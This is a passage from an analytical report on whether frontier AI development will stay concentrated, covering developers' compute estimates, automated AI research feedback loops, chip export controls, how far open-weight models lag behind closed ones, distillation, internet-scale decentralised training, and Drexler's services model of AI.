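Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Reliable figures mostly end in 2024, and developers have not published the training compute for the closed models of 2026, so outsiders have to estimate how many chips each developer uses.

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives such estimates for five US developers. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The totals cover research, training and running models for users.

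| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median estimate) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its computing capacity over time, measured in electrical power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough to power roughly 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew even faster over those two years, about 17-fold, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

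The final training run is only a small part of the expense. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs used 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Most of the rest went on experiments and on models that never became products. A newcomer with the money for one very large run may still be unable to afford the many smaller runs needed to work out which large run is worth doing.

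Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI also estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These estimates are based on company disclosures and analysts' reports, and leave out some owners.

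However, owning chips doesn't put a company at the frontier. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, while Microsoft and Amazon own vast numbers of chips but have less advanced AI laboratories than Google or Meta. SpaceX now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of its rivals in AI. A newcomer with enough money could rent too, so the barrier is mainly financial, as long as chip owners are willing to supply a competitor.

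More compute doesn't guarantee a better model either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives ratings from Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic had the top rating (1,503), followed by xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481). On the usual rating formula, Anthropic's best model would win about 53% of comparisons with OpenAI's. Alibaba (1,449) and DeepSeek (1,424) were not far behind. Of the top four, OpenAI probably had the most compute at the end of 2025, and xAI had about a third as much.

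Votes on single answers may miss differences that matter in long technical projects. Even so, these ratings don't suggest that one company is pulling ahead of the others. They are consistent with a frontier of about half a dozen companies, which was still far fewer than wanted to be there.

Older abilities take much less compute to reach than new ones. GPT-4 was at the frontier in 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs of that size at the same time.

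### How automated research could widen a lead

A lead in compute might turn into a larger lead if AI systems take over the work of improving AI:

1. A developer finishes a stronger model and uses it internally before competitors have anything as good.

2. The model writes code, runs experiments and finds ways to get more out of the same compute.

3. The developer's next model is therefore better than its chips alone would have allowed, and is also better at research.

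4. Competitors with weaker models gain less from each round, unless they can buy, copy or rediscover what the leader has.

The gap in ability could grow even if competitors stayed three months behind. A three-month lead matters little when models improve slowly, but if progress speeds up, the leader's model could become far more capable in that time.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 members of the company's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without AI.

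Anthropic also gives each new model the same exercise, which is to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

Models are weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course, and had another Claude model compare the researcher's choice with models' suggestions. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

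By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not working fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

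These figures mostly measure activity, and they come from companies with a commercial interest in impressive results. They do show that developers can increasingly get research done by spending on compute. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day at list prices, and a tenth of researchers used more than $7,000. A smaller laboratory with equally talented staff might not be able to match that usage.

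Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the process could keep speeding up without any growth in staff or compute. They multiply three quantities:

- How much more efficient algorithms become, in the long run, for each 1% increase in research effort. They estimate about 1%.

- How much research effort rises with each extra point on the capabilities index. This is the quantity they know least about.

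- How strongly greater algorithmic efficiency raises the index. Their estimate is 6.5, meaning that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1. Given the two known values, this requires each index point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which comes to about 9% a point when spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues therefore judge that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

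Feedback below the threshold can still help the leader. At 9% per point, the product is a little under 0.6, so a permanent 10% boost to research produces a further boost of nearly 6%, then about 3%, and so on. In the long run, the total boost is more than twice the original. The developer that gets the boost first therefore gains more than it would from an ordinary improvement in its tools.

The calculation is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of a tenfold annual gain across the whole training process. Using that figure in their formula lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, below the 9% estimate.

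However, the 9% is probably too high. Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes an August report in which Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled its research speed. Even a doubling over the same 16 points would be only about 4% a point, below both thresholds. The judgement that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining seems right on balance, but the exact distance from the threshold is too uncertain to carry much weight. An average since early 2025 could also hide a recent jump. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

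Even above the threshold, acceleration might soon stop. If half of training compute goes to a process that AI can improve and half to one that it can't, improving the first can never save more than half the total. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They also think AI could get much better at tasks with quick, checkable results, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at the broader work that matters to the economy. A company could then have a large lead in AI research tools but a much smaller one in products.

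### Can chip controls keep China behind?

Amodei applies the scaling argument to countries. In the July post that set out Anthropic's position on open weights, he wrote that China has limited capacity to make its own chips and so, because of the scaling laws, "cannot build more powerful models than the US without US chips". He wants the United States to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to act against smuggling. He concedes that distillation could bring Chinese developers within a few months of the US frontier, but not level with it.

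The ownership figures support him on the size of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any of the top US cloud companies, and that their share had been falling. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. One study estimated, with wide uncertainty, that over 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but China would need millions to come close to the American total.

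One very large project could be enough to build the strongest model, however, so a national total is not quite the right measure. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world's supply, China has about 1 million. OpenAI used 1.74 million, and devoted only about half of its compute in 2025 to research and training. If the Chinese government could put every chip in the country into one project, that project would have about as much compute for research and training as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. In practice, the chips belong to many companies that need them for their own customers, and chips of different makes are hard to combine. These obstacles are political and practical, and do not follow from the scaling laws.

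The scaling laws also imply that having less compute delays a developer more than it permanently shuts it out. Suppose compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, and a Chinese developer has the same algorithms as the US leader but a fifth of the compute. It would reach each level of ability about nine months after the leader. To overtake the leader, it would need better algorithms, a faster-growing supply of chips, or a slowdown in the United States.

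Amodei's condition, "without US chips", may not hold either. In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that Nvidia was preparing to sell its H200 chip to China, after tighter controls on a weaker chip had interrupted official exports. Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power as measured by rated speed, which may not match real performance. If Huawei's output grows fast enough, export controls will matter less for finished chips and more for chipmaking equipment.

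The evidence suggests that China's developers are unlikely to take the lead while the country's chip supply stays this far behind, but it doesn't support Amodei's stronger claim that they cannot. How much the controls achieve also depends on the value of a lead of several months, which could be great if automated research speeds up sharply.

### Where the chain may break

The scaling formula already includes diminishing returns, which have a mixed effect on concentration. They make each improvement more expensive, which drives developers out. But they mean that a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute doesn't build models that are ten times worse. If customers stop noticing the difference, the leader will struggle to recover its costs.

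Anthropic itself describes a future in which returns to scale flatten. More compute and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case further progress would need a new idea. The company thinks this unlikely because none of the trends it measures has begun to flatten. If it happened, followers could catch up while the leaders looked for the new idea, and nothing in the scaling laws implies that the largest company would find it first.

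Data could run short before compute does. An infinitely large model trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens as Chinchilla would still have nearly half of Chinchilla's reducible error. Developers can respond by filtering text better, or by paying for expert answers and purpose-built training tasks, which rich developers can more easily afford. Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems could help to design such tasks.

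Better algorithms could help smaller developers compete by getting more from the same chips, but they appear to have helped the largest developers more. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, estimate that better algorithms for the main stage of training have multiplied what developers get from the same compute by 2.5 a year at frontier scale and only 1.5 at small scale. Over three years, that compounds to nearly 16 times for the largest developers and about 3.4 times for small ones. The difference might arise because companies that expect more compute every year have little reason to search for methods that work best at small scale, so such methods may exist undiscovered.

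Developers have to divide their chips between training models and running them. A model performs about two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes, so a larger model takes more compute to run. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving its roughly one billion users, a larger share than in 2024. A developer with few customers could put nearly all its chips into research. But customers bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, so in the long run a large user base probably helps the leaders more than it hurts them.

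Physical supply may set the earliest limit. If OpenAI's power use kept tripling every year, it would reach about 51 gigawatts by the end of 2028, about as much as 40 million American homes use. Local opposition stopped at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Economist figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, and cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. Basil Halperin, one of their co-authors, argues that the economy might not grow fast enough to keep funding AI research at the present rate.

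A shortage of power or chips would slow the leaders, but it would help smaller developers only if they could still get some of the supply. Companies that already own many chips could keep using them while newcomers waited for theirs. The frontier would then advance more slowly, but much the same companies would be there.

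## How advanced capability spreads beyond the leading companies

The decentralised camp can accept that only a few companies will pay for the largest training runs. It forecasts that abilities that once cost a fortune to create will then become cheap enough for many others to build, own and change. This could happen in three ways. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Followers copy the leaders' published methods or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. And people with modest amounts of hardware could pool it over the internet to train large models.

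### How long a follower needs to catch up

Suppose a leader trains a model today with k times as much compute as a follower has. Every year, better algorithms divide the compute needed for that level of ability by a factor e (not the mathematical constant), and the follower's own compute grows by a factor g. After t years, the follower can do what would have taken (eg)^t times its present compute. It matches the leader's old model when (eg)^t equals k, so:

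t = ln k / ln(eg)

If the leader has ten times the follower's compute and the follower's compute doesn't grow, the lag is about 25 months if efficiency triples every year and about 15 months if it improves sixfold every year. The lag is much shorter if the follower's compute also grows.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (e) | Lag if the follower's compute stays the same (g = 1) | Lag if it triples every year (g = 3) |
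|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 13 months |
| 6 | 15 months | 10 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 8 months |

By then the leader has a newer model, and if both increase their compute at the same rate, the lag stays constant.

The right value of e depends on how much of the training process it covers. The estimates in the previous section ran from 2.5 a year, for the main stage of training at frontier scale, to about 10 for the whole process. In *Kimi K3*, the documentation for the model of that name, Moonshot AI claims about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. This is Moonshot's own measurement, but it agrees with the lower estimate.

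The formula also assumes that a follower learns each new technique as soon as the leader does. If the leader keeps its techniques secret for six months, a follower whose compute isn't growing needs six months longer. So the second mechanism, copying, affects how well the first one works.

### Copying methods

In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI considers how companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute might compensate for having less. They could invent better algorithms faster than the leaders, copy the leaders' inventions, or use the leaders' models. Only the first could put them ahead, and any of these closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

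Epoch AI doubts that followers will out-invent the leaders. Testing whether an idea still works at large scale takes a lot of compute, and the leaders have more of it. They can also pay researchers more: junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Scarcity does push followers towards bold ways of saving compute, and DeepSeek has produced several.

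Copying an invention is easier than making it first. Ideas spread through papers, through researchers who change jobs or talk to friends, and through the knowledge that something can be done. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published limited information. OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and several other companies had their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a very rough guess of ten times as many for o1.

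Leaders can copy too, especially from rivals that publish their weights and methods. A follower that understood a new technique on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), two Chinese developers, use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. If copying spared them the research, experiments should take up a smaller share of their compute.

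### Distillation

Training on a stronger model's answers gives followers a more one-sided advantage. A developer collects questions on the tasks it wants its model to do, such as mathematics or programming. It sends them to the stronger model, throws out answers that fail a check, and trains its own model to predict the remaining answers token by token. Its model can then learn a way of solving problems that the stronger model's developer found by expensive trial and error.

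DeepSeek tried this with R1 as the teacher and several of Alibaba's Qwen models as students. Epoch AI gives their scores:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
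| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

GPQA's science questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The smallest student model kept most of its teacher's skill at routine mathematics but very little of its skill at science. Distillation therefore looks far more powerful in tests of mathematics alone than in tests of broad ability.

Distillation needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from conversations with Claude. Epoch AI tentatively concludes from patchy evidence that distillation can reduce the compute needed severalfold across a broad range of tasks, but probably not tenfold. One of its better examples is OLMo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth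 as many tokens. Distillation was only part of how OLMo 3 was trained, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation saved.

Followers still have to do some of the expensive work themselves. Strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires reinforcement learning at scale.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index to measure how far open-weight models lagged behind closed models on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

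The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamplings of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When Epoch AI required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average score gap was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

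In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such simulations, and a model may stall in them through poor planning as well as poor hacking.

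Other measurements fall in a similar range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months on a cyber index in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Mozilla found a lag of about 4.4 months using data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) used Artificial Analysis's index to match GLM-5.2 with a closed model 3.4 months older.

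| Measure | Period or date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks combined (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter definition |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Length of task completed (Mozilla) | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
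| Cyber index (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

### Why the measured lag is shorter than the formula's

These lags are all well below 15 to 25 months. With a tenfold disadvantage in compute, a four-month lag would require e times g to be 1,000, and nobody believes it is that high.

The disadvantage seems real. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 of January 2026 scored 148.2 after about 5.8 × 10²⁴ training operations. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 less than six months earlier with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, but if it is right and efficiency alone explains the similar scores, efficiency would have to improve about 170-fold a year.

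Growing compute and copying together explain much more. Suppose the follower's compute triples every year, efficiency also triples, and distillation makes a tenfold gap act like a 2.5-fold gap. The formula then gives a lag of five months. These values are plausible, but other combinations would fit equally well, so the match doesn't show how much of the catching up comes from copying.

The tests may also make open models look closer to the leading companies' models than they are. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Epoch can score only models with enough public results, and the leading companies sometimes withhold their best models. When they release one, their safeguards can lower its score. In Moonshot's tests, Claude Fable 5 fell back to a substitute model on 35% of the tasks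 in one coding benchmark.

AISI, by contrast, may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. On balance, a lag of about six months seems a better estimate than four, though that is still far shorter than one would expect from compute alone.

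### Kimi K3 and later releases

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July, according to SemiAnalysis. It met that deadline. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters. Many of them are divided into 896 groups called experts, and the model selects 16 experts for each token, so it uses only 104 billion parameters at a time. Moonshot also released some of the software it used for training and for running AI agents, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

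In Moonshot AI's own table, K3 nearly matched GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of command-line work (88.3 against 88.8) and beat every closed model listed at browsing the web. It trailed Claude Fable 5 on hard software projects (81.2 against 86.6) and GPT-5.6 Sol on research-level physics (23.4 against 32.3). In head-to-head comparisons of professional work, Fable 5's rating was 61 points higher than K3's, which means it would win about 59% of the time. Mozilla puts that gap at 92 points, a win rate of about 63%.

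K3 was also fairly expensive for an open model, at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, because Moonshot was charging for quality. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts this with R1, which had been a cheap substitute for the leading models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

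The next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is K3 with further training. It appeared on Moonshot's service on 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of its weights on 5 November. In Moonshot's tests, it scored 65.7% on a new version of the command-line benchmark, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%) and ahead of GPT-6 Astra (58.2%). Nobody had checked these results independently when news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* covered the announcement.

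Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data from the training material before releasing the weights. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the public model solved 81% of the problems in one security test, against 90.5% for a version without the restrictions. An open-weight developer can therefore keep a more capable model for itself, and a small lag in general ability can hide a larger one in a particular field.

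The leading closed models improved again almost at once. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships from Anthropic on 9 November, from Google between 10 and 18 November, and from OpenAI on 17 November. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a set of hard software projects, compared with 62.3% for Opus 5.5. A lag measured on 5 November would have been shorter than one measured two weeks later, so averages over several months are more informative.

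Capability is also spreading to smaller models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents an open model with 375 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active. On one test of using software tools, the model led the open-weight models in the paper's comparison and came close to Claude Sonnet 5, a closed model below the top of Anthropic's range. It was weaker at web browsing.

### A large share of use and a small share of revenue

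Mozilla's first report on open AI, published in July 2026, put open models at roughly a third of real-world use but only 4% of revenue. By those figures, a closed model earns about twelve times as much as an open one for the same amount of use. The usage figure is uncertain. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same report for a share of 20% of tokens, which would lower the ratio to six.

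Mozilla's usage analysis draws on OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many different models, Carey explains in *Mozilla Report*. Its customers have therefore already chosen a service that offers models from many developers. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens there in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. The wider market looks very different, and OpenRouter's rankings are a poor guide to which chatbots people use on their phones. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* reports that Chinese laboratories had about three-quarters of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2026, but also cites Lowy Institute figures in which American models had 81% of AI app downloads in the third quarter.

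Developers of open models earn little partly because the models are open. Once the weights are public, any company with suitable servers can sell access to the model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. The original developer earns nothing from a rival host unless the model's licence requires payment. UA.News reports that paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 44-fold between January and November 2026 while spending grew only 7.6-fold, because the average price fell by 83%. These figures also cover closed models.

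Low prices benefit users, but revenue matters to the forecast because it pays for the next model. A developer with a third of the use and a twenty-fifth of the income has to find money elsewhere, from investors, a government or another line of business. Moonshot is trying to recover some of that income through its newer licence. According to Metro Libre, a company earning more than $20 million a year must reach an agreement with Moonshot before selling access to K3.1 Pro.

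Running a model is also harder than downloading it. In a survey for Mozilla, 79% of developers used open models, but only 51% had put one into a working product, compared with 63% for closed models. Developers named the cost of infrastructure as an obstacle most often, at 27%, while only 17% said open models weren't good enough.

### Does a steady lag disperse power?

If open models stay half a year behind, anyone with suitable hardware can have the capabilities that only the leading companies had six months earlier. A hospital or a small country could keep using and adapting K3 even if every open developer stopped publishing. This limits what the leading companies can do to their customers, but it is less clear whether it limits their power over everyone else.

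Followers catch up quickly partly through distillation, which requires access to a stronger model, and the leaders are restricting access to some of theirs. TecAdmin notes that Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on biology and hacking, is available only to organisations that Anthropic has verified and to some business customers. If the companies kept whole generations of models to themselves, followers could not distil them, and outsiders might not know how far behind the followers had fallen.

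The lag also depends on a handful of companies continuing to publish their models' weights. Epoch AI observes that developers switch both to and from open weights. Baidu turned to open weights after DeepSeek's success, while Meta went from championing open models to planning a closed one, then returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer. Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most widely used open families, yet TecAdmin lists Alibaba's November 2026 flagship, Qwen4-Max, as available only through an API. If Moonshot and Z.ai did the same, the measured lag could double within a few months without any change in who can build advanced models.

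Download figures suggest a wider spread. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers' share of downloads on its site rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, while industry's share fell from around 70% to 37%. These figures are good evidence that many people modify models, but poor evidence of how many can train one from scratch, because an independent developer can publish a modified version of Qwen without having the means to train the original.

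Hardware further limits who can run advanced models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, most of them stored as 4-bit numbers, so they take up about 1.4 terabytes, more than forty times the memory of a top consumer graphics card. Mozilla finds that the best model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

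A given lag matters more when progress is faster. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete has been doubling every 5.5 months, so with a lag of 4.4 months, they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the length doubled every two months, with the same lag they could complete tasks nearly five times as long. Even without such acceleration, a sudden jump in a single field can matter a great deal. In April 2026, AISI recorded one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it says that its measured lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump.

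A steady lag therefore spreads the ability to use and adapt slightly older AI much more widely than the ability to build the newest. Spreading older AI may be enough to prevent a monopoly on everyday services, but it would not stop a leader that could gain a decisive advantage in six months.

### Training on scattered machines

Pooled training could reduce dependence on a few open developers, because people without a data centre could make large models themselves. Gensyn, a company that builds networks for pooled training, adds that researchers would be freer to share their work if they didn't have to earn back an enormous compute bill.

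The main technical obstacle is communication. When many machines train one model in the usual way, each holds a full copy, processes its own batch of text and computes a gradient, the set of changes to the weights that would reduce the error. The machines then average their gradients and update their copies before any takes the next step. In a data centre, very fast cables carry this traffic. Over an ordinary connection, a machine training a 10-billion-weight model has to send 10 billion 16-bit values at every step, or 160 billion bits, which takes 160 seconds at 1 gigabit a second.

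Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, found a way to communicate much less often:

1. Every group of machines starts with the same copy of the model.

2. Each group trains alone for many steps on its own data, changing its copy as it goes.

3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with, which gives its total update.

4. The groups exchange these updates and average them.

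5. A second algorithm applies the average to the shared model. It also carries over some of the direction of earlier updates, which makes progress smoother.

6. Everyone copies the new shared model and starts again.

With eight groups of machines, the method matched ordinary training while using 500 times less communication. It also worked when some machines dropped out or joined partway through.

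For the model with 10 billion weights, sending each value in 8 bits instead of 16 cuts an exchange to 80 seconds. If the groups exchange updates only once every 100 steps, that averages 0.8 seconds a step, 1/200 of the earlier time.

INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect trained over the internet, used these settings for a model of that size. Its machines trained independently for about 38 minutes and then spent about 7 minutes exchanging updates, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). This exchange took longer than the ideal 80 seconds, but still only about a sixth of the total time. If the machines had needed to communicate for 160 seconds at every step, they would have spent nearly 90% of their time waiting.

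When groups train copies of a model separately, the copies drift in different directions, and averaging them loses some of the learning. A later study found that going from one group to eight was like losing a third of the training compute. In a long extrapolation of that trend, Epoch AI estimates that training across 10,000 groups would need about six times the compute of ordinary training.

Other methods suit smaller machines. The start-up Pluralis splits the model so that each participant holds only some of its layers and passes intermediate results to the next. This works better for bigger models, because computation grows faster than the traffic between participants. Reinforcement learning also works well across scattered machines, which can generate attempts at a problem while a central group updates the model. Prime Intellect did this for INTELLECT-2 with more than 800 machines, but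 used a centralised cluster for the larger INTELLECT-3.

### How far internet training is from the frontier

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI listed three models among the largest trained from scratch over the internet: INTELLECT-1 with 10 billion parameters, Pluralis's Protocol Model with 8 billion, and Nous Research's Consilience with 40 billion. Training each one took between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about 1,000 times fewer than frontier models such as Grok 4. A 72-billion-parameter model from Covenant AI was still in training.

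Experts have come to see decentralised training as more feasible. In March 2025 the researcher Ege Erdil told Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that training a frontier model across ordinary computers was almost impossible. By December, Epoch AI thought that combining known techniques would probably make frontier-scale training over the internet feasible, though nobody had tested all of them together or at that size.

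Finding enough chips is the harder problem. The compute used in the largest training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. Epoch AI calculates that internet training would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued, but it doubts that the faster one can last that long. It looks at two earlier projects to judge how big a voluntary network could become.

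Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to study proteins, is the largest such project so far. At its peak it could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly as many as GPT-4's training took. The machines that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, which would buy enough AI hardware to train a model at or beyond the 2025 frontier. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and the owners of idle AI chips would want a comparable reward. The two comparisons suggest that training networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger than those of 2025. Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, but could produce larger open models some way behind it.

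### Scattered hardware and scattered control

Techniques like DiLoCo can help large companies as well as small developers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes a large company that trains across several of its own sites from a community that trains over the internet with no central point of control. Leading companies already do the first, as Google did with Gemini models. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a company that can't get 10 gigawatts of electricity in one place could build smaller data centres near different power stations and run them as a single cluster. The same executives would still decide what to train and whether to release it, even with the hardware spread over a continent.

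Projects that train a model over the internet can also be centrally controlled. A start-up may choose the data, write the software and decide what counts as an acceptable contribution, while thousands of participants supply only chips. If each participant holds only a few of the model's layers, as in Pluralis's method, none can run the finished model alone. They gain a share of control only if the project gives them the complete weights or a vote on how the model is used.

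Control over a model can also be shared when the hardware is centralised. Mozilla describes a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on a few public supercomputers and then released the weights, data and code. Anyone with enough compute can repeat that work or change it.

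## Many specialised agents or one general model

Small developers might not need to match the largest model. If many specialised AI systems could together do what one general model does, each would need far less training, and different people could build and own them. Supporters of this idea forecast that general capability will first appear in a population of systems. Many also think this would be safer, or better for discovery, than relying on a single powerful model.

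### Drexler's services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), by a co-founder of the Foresight Institute, is the most detailed early account of advanced AI as many specialised systems. It describes advanced AI as a collection of services, which it calls Comprehensive AI Services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. High-level services, such as designing an aircraft, use and coordinate narrower ones.

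Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new abilities, and this ability can itself be a service. If a customer wants something that no existing system does, one set of services interprets and clarifies the request. Others design, build and test a new system, then monitor it in use and upgrade it. Development services can also produce better development services, so AI research could speed up without any system rewriting itself.

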